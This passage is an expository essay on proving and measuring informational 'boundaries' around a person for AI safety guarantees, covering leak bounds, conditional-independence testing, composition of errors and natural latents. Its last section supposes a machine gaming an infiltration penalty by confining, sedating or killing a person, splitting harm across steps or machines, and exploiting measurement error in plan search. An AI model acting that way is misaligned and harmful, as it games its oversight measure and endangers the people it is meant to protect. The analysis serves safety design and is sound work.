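A better comparison uses a decision rule that the designer fixes before anyone switches on the machine. Suppose this rule gives her a one-in-a-billion chance of dying at each step, or 0.1% over a million steps. If the machine raises that chance to one in a million, the rule's description error is about 0.000021 nats per step. Most of this is infiltration, and the rest arises because the rule no longer gives the right odds. Keeping the whole error below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per step would guarantee that her risk over the million steps is at most 1.1%.

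The permitted error shrinks as the period gets longer, unless the damage heals. Perrone derives a data processing inequality, which implies that putting two distributions through the same process never makes them easier to tell apart. A body that repairs itself can make them harder to tell apart. If each step removes at least 10% of any difference in probabilities and adds at most ε, the difference never exceeds 10ε, however long the machine runs. This would help with injuries that heal, such as bruises, but not with death. Applying the argument to people would require a theorem about which injuries heal and how fast, and no such theorem exists.

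### What measurements can show

A designer who cannot prove a limit on the leak might try to measure it instead. In practice, the designer would measure summaries, such as the averages Pearson took for his spots, which give only a lower limit on the full leak. A measured value of zero therefore does not prove that a boundary holds, though a large value is evidence against it.

For example, suppose twenty one-bit memories in someone's head take random values at each step, except that an outside device makes the number of ones even or odd according to a secret bit. Any nineteen of the memories are random and independent of the secret bit, so an observer who records only nineteen finds no leak. Recording all twenty reveals the bit every time. But analyzing more variables is not always feasible. Pearson could not have run his estimator on the full chemical fields, because such estimates get much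 worse as the number of variables grows.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that complete data would not solve the problem either. If the boundary variable is continuous, like a temperature, a test might be required to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the interior and exterior are independent given the boundary. Such a test detects any particular leak at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

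An exact temperature practically never occurs twice, so the data contain no two cases with the same boundary state to compare. The later decimals of the temperature might also encode the state of the interior. The exterior would then add no information about the interior once the exact temperature was known, and no finite sample can rule out every possible code. Shah and Peters show that some leaky distributions differ from every leak-free one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event, so the theorem is not limited to leaks too slight to matter.

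Strictly speaking, data can neither refute nor certify a boundary without further assumptions. Pearson tested his method on 48 artificial data sets with the independence built in, and it gave false alarms about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. This is good evidence that the method controls false alarms on similar data, but the theorem means that no such check could cover all data.

Shah and Peters also describe assumptions that make testing possible. If the boundary has only a few states, one can run an ordinary independence test within each. If the interior and exterior depend on the boundary in a reasonably smooth way, one can predict each from the boundary and test whether the prediction errors are correlated. This test would miss a leak that made the interior fluctuate more widely without changing its average. Testing is also possible if the distribution of one side given the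 boundary is already known. An experimenter who sets the exterior with her own random number generator knows that distribution, so intervening solves a statistical problem as well as a causal one.

Experiments still cannot rule out rare disasters with a practical number of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below one in a million takes about three million trials in which it never happens. Nobody could run those trials on people, so the guarantee would have to rest mainly on knowledge of how the machine and the body work.

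### Joining imperfect boundaries

Connecting systems with exact boundaries produces a larger system with an exact boundary, but real systems have some infiltration. Low infiltration in the parts doesn't ensure low infiltration in the whole, because connecting systems can change how often each one encounters a given state. If the person in the first example acquires a neighbour that produces the deadly state half the time, her infiltration rises from 0.000015 to 0.69 nats, although nothing about her has changed.

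Worst-case measures do not have this problem. Perrone defines the distance between two random processes as the largest relative entropy between their outputs over all inputs. He proves that the distance between two wired systems is at most the sum of the distances between their corresponding parts. To apply this result, one replaces each leaky part with the most similar part that has an exact boundary. If each replacement is within ε of the original at every step, then n parts running for T steps stay within n·T·ε of a system with exact boundaries.

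One more result turns this distance into a limit on the leak. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, show that if a distribution is within ε of one that factorises in a certain way, then it comes within ε of factorising that way itself. Whole-path separation is a factorisation of this kind, so for any group of the parts

leak(T) ≤ n·T·ε

where leak(T) is again the information that the two sides' histories share given the boundary's. This requires that the parts start out separated and that chance acts on each of them independently. Joining approximately bounded systems therefore does give an approximately bounded whole, as long as "approximately" refers to the worst case.

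The limit is useful for small systems. A thousand devices that each leak at most 10⁻⁹ nats per step will together leak at most 0.001 nats in a thousand steps. But a human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, and at the same rate the inequality would allow 30,000 nats in a single step. Many of those leaks only pass between cells of the same body. Keeping them in the idealised system too would remove them from the total, but someone would first have to work out which leaks cross the skin.

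*Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (2024) proves that distances also add up in this way for total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Later papers give rules for calculating such distances directly from diagrams. *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (2025) does this for total variation, and Sarkis and Zanasi's *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) does it for relative entropy in systems built from yes-or-no variables. Sarkis and Zanasi's rules are complete, meaning they suffice to derive every true limit on the distance between two diagrams. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded this work. The rules still require someone to draw the diagrams first.

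When a model is simplified in steps, the total error can be larger than the sum of the errors from each step. Exact simplifications compose into an exact simplification, but Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that approximate ones can fail to compose in this way. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Deleting the influence of one changes the predicted temperatures by a relative entropy of 0.22, and then deleting the influence of the other changes them by 0.39, but the final model differs from the original by 1.52. They also construct cases in which the total error is arbitrarily large even though the error from each step is arbitrarily small.

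This is consistent with Perrone's theorem, which adds up errors in different parts of a system, whereas Rischel and Weichwald change the same prediction twice. Relative entropy does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. They propose another measure of error that does. On their measure, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole change has an error of 0.37. A proof about a simplified model of a person would need a measure like this, or its conclusions might not apply to the more detailed model that was simplified.

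### When two observers must agree

A guarantee is also of little use if the machine and its inspectors draw the person's boundary in different places. The main theorem of Wentworth and Lorell describes when two observers must have a concept in common. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a hidden, or latent, variable of their own. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

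- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's variable.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ is enough on its own to determine Alice's variable.

The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent for two distant portions of it. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides no further information about the other.

If Alice's variable is natural, then any variable Bob uses to make X₁ and X₂ independent must determine hers. Her variable is contained in both X₁ and X₂, and everything they share has to go through Bob's. The theorem also allows for errors:

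H(Alice's | Bob's) ≤ ε_med + 2·ε_red

The left side is the average uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains given Bob's. The first error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ share given Bob's variable, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing just one of X₁ and X₂.

In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is whether the first batch came out mostly heads. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about her variable. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so ε_med is zero, and knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable.

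Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since conditioning on either one trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's variable determines hers only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers.

For boundaries, let X₁ be the interior, X₂ the exterior and Alice's variable the boundary. A Markov blanket satisfies mediation by definition but usually fails redundancy. With the three beads joined by springs, an outer bead's position explains only half the variance in the middle bead's position. But if an isolated computer and its operator both keep a complete record of the text on the terminal, and nothing else gets in or out, the transcript is a natural latent for the two sides' histories. An engineer who drew the boundary at the voltages in the terminal's cable could work out the transcript from them. People's surroundings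 do not normally keep such a complete record of what they see and do.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed how to split the world into X₁ and X₂, which is most of what they might disagree about when defining a boundary. It tolerates errors in the two conditions, but requires their predictions about X₁ and X₂ to be identical. Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples suggests a partial way to avoid the first assumption. If part of a system's state persists while the rest is scrambled, the persistent part is roughly a natural latent for the system's earlier and later states. Alice and Bob can agree on two times without agreeing where a person ends, so this might help them agree on what lasts. They would still need a theorem for identifying which of the lasting things are part of the person.

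### Machines that optimise the measure

Rewarding a machine for low measured infiltration gives it a reason to reduce the measurement by any available means. The woman who sat in the sun had an infiltration of 60 bits in an hour. A robot penalized for each bit could reduce this to zero by locking her in a dark room at a constant temperature. It could also kill her at a time fixed in advance, which would add no infiltration because nothing about her death would depend on chance.

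Capacity closes both loopholes. It includes the effect of sunlight whether or not the sun is shining, and it compares what happens if the robot attacks with what happens if it doesn't. But the robot might reduce her capacity by sedating her, since a sedated brain responds to less. Comparing her with a decision rule fixed in advance would reveal the sedation, because the rule describes her when she is awake. Neither measure would stop the robot from persuading her to harm herself, since speech enters through the proper part of her boundary.

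A machine can get around a limit on each step by doing harm in many small steps, or a limit on each machine by sharing the work with others. The chain rule suggests setting one limit for the whole period, and the result on joining systems suggests setting one for all the machines together.

Searching through many plans also makes measurements less reliable, even if the machine isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose it compares a million plans that each leak 0.01 nats per step, with independent, normally distributed measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 0.002 nats. The lowest measurement will typically be about 0.0003 nats, only because that plan's error happened to be the most negative.

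Measuring the chosen plan again with new data would usually show how much it really leaks. The designer could instead allow for the size of the search. Being 95% confident about all million plans at once requires adding about 5.3 standard deviations to each measurement, which raises the lowest figure to about 0.011 nats. Neither correction works if every measurement misses the same thing. If the instruments read only nineteen of the twenty memories in the earlier example, a thorough search may well find the plan that leaks through all twenty.

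A limit proved for every possible plan would hold however many plans the machine searched, because it doesn't depend on measurements that might come out well by chance. But the proof is about a model of the world, and a powerful search may find a plan that is safe in the model but harmful in reality. The chosen plan would therefore still be worth testing with random interventions, even after it has been proved safe.
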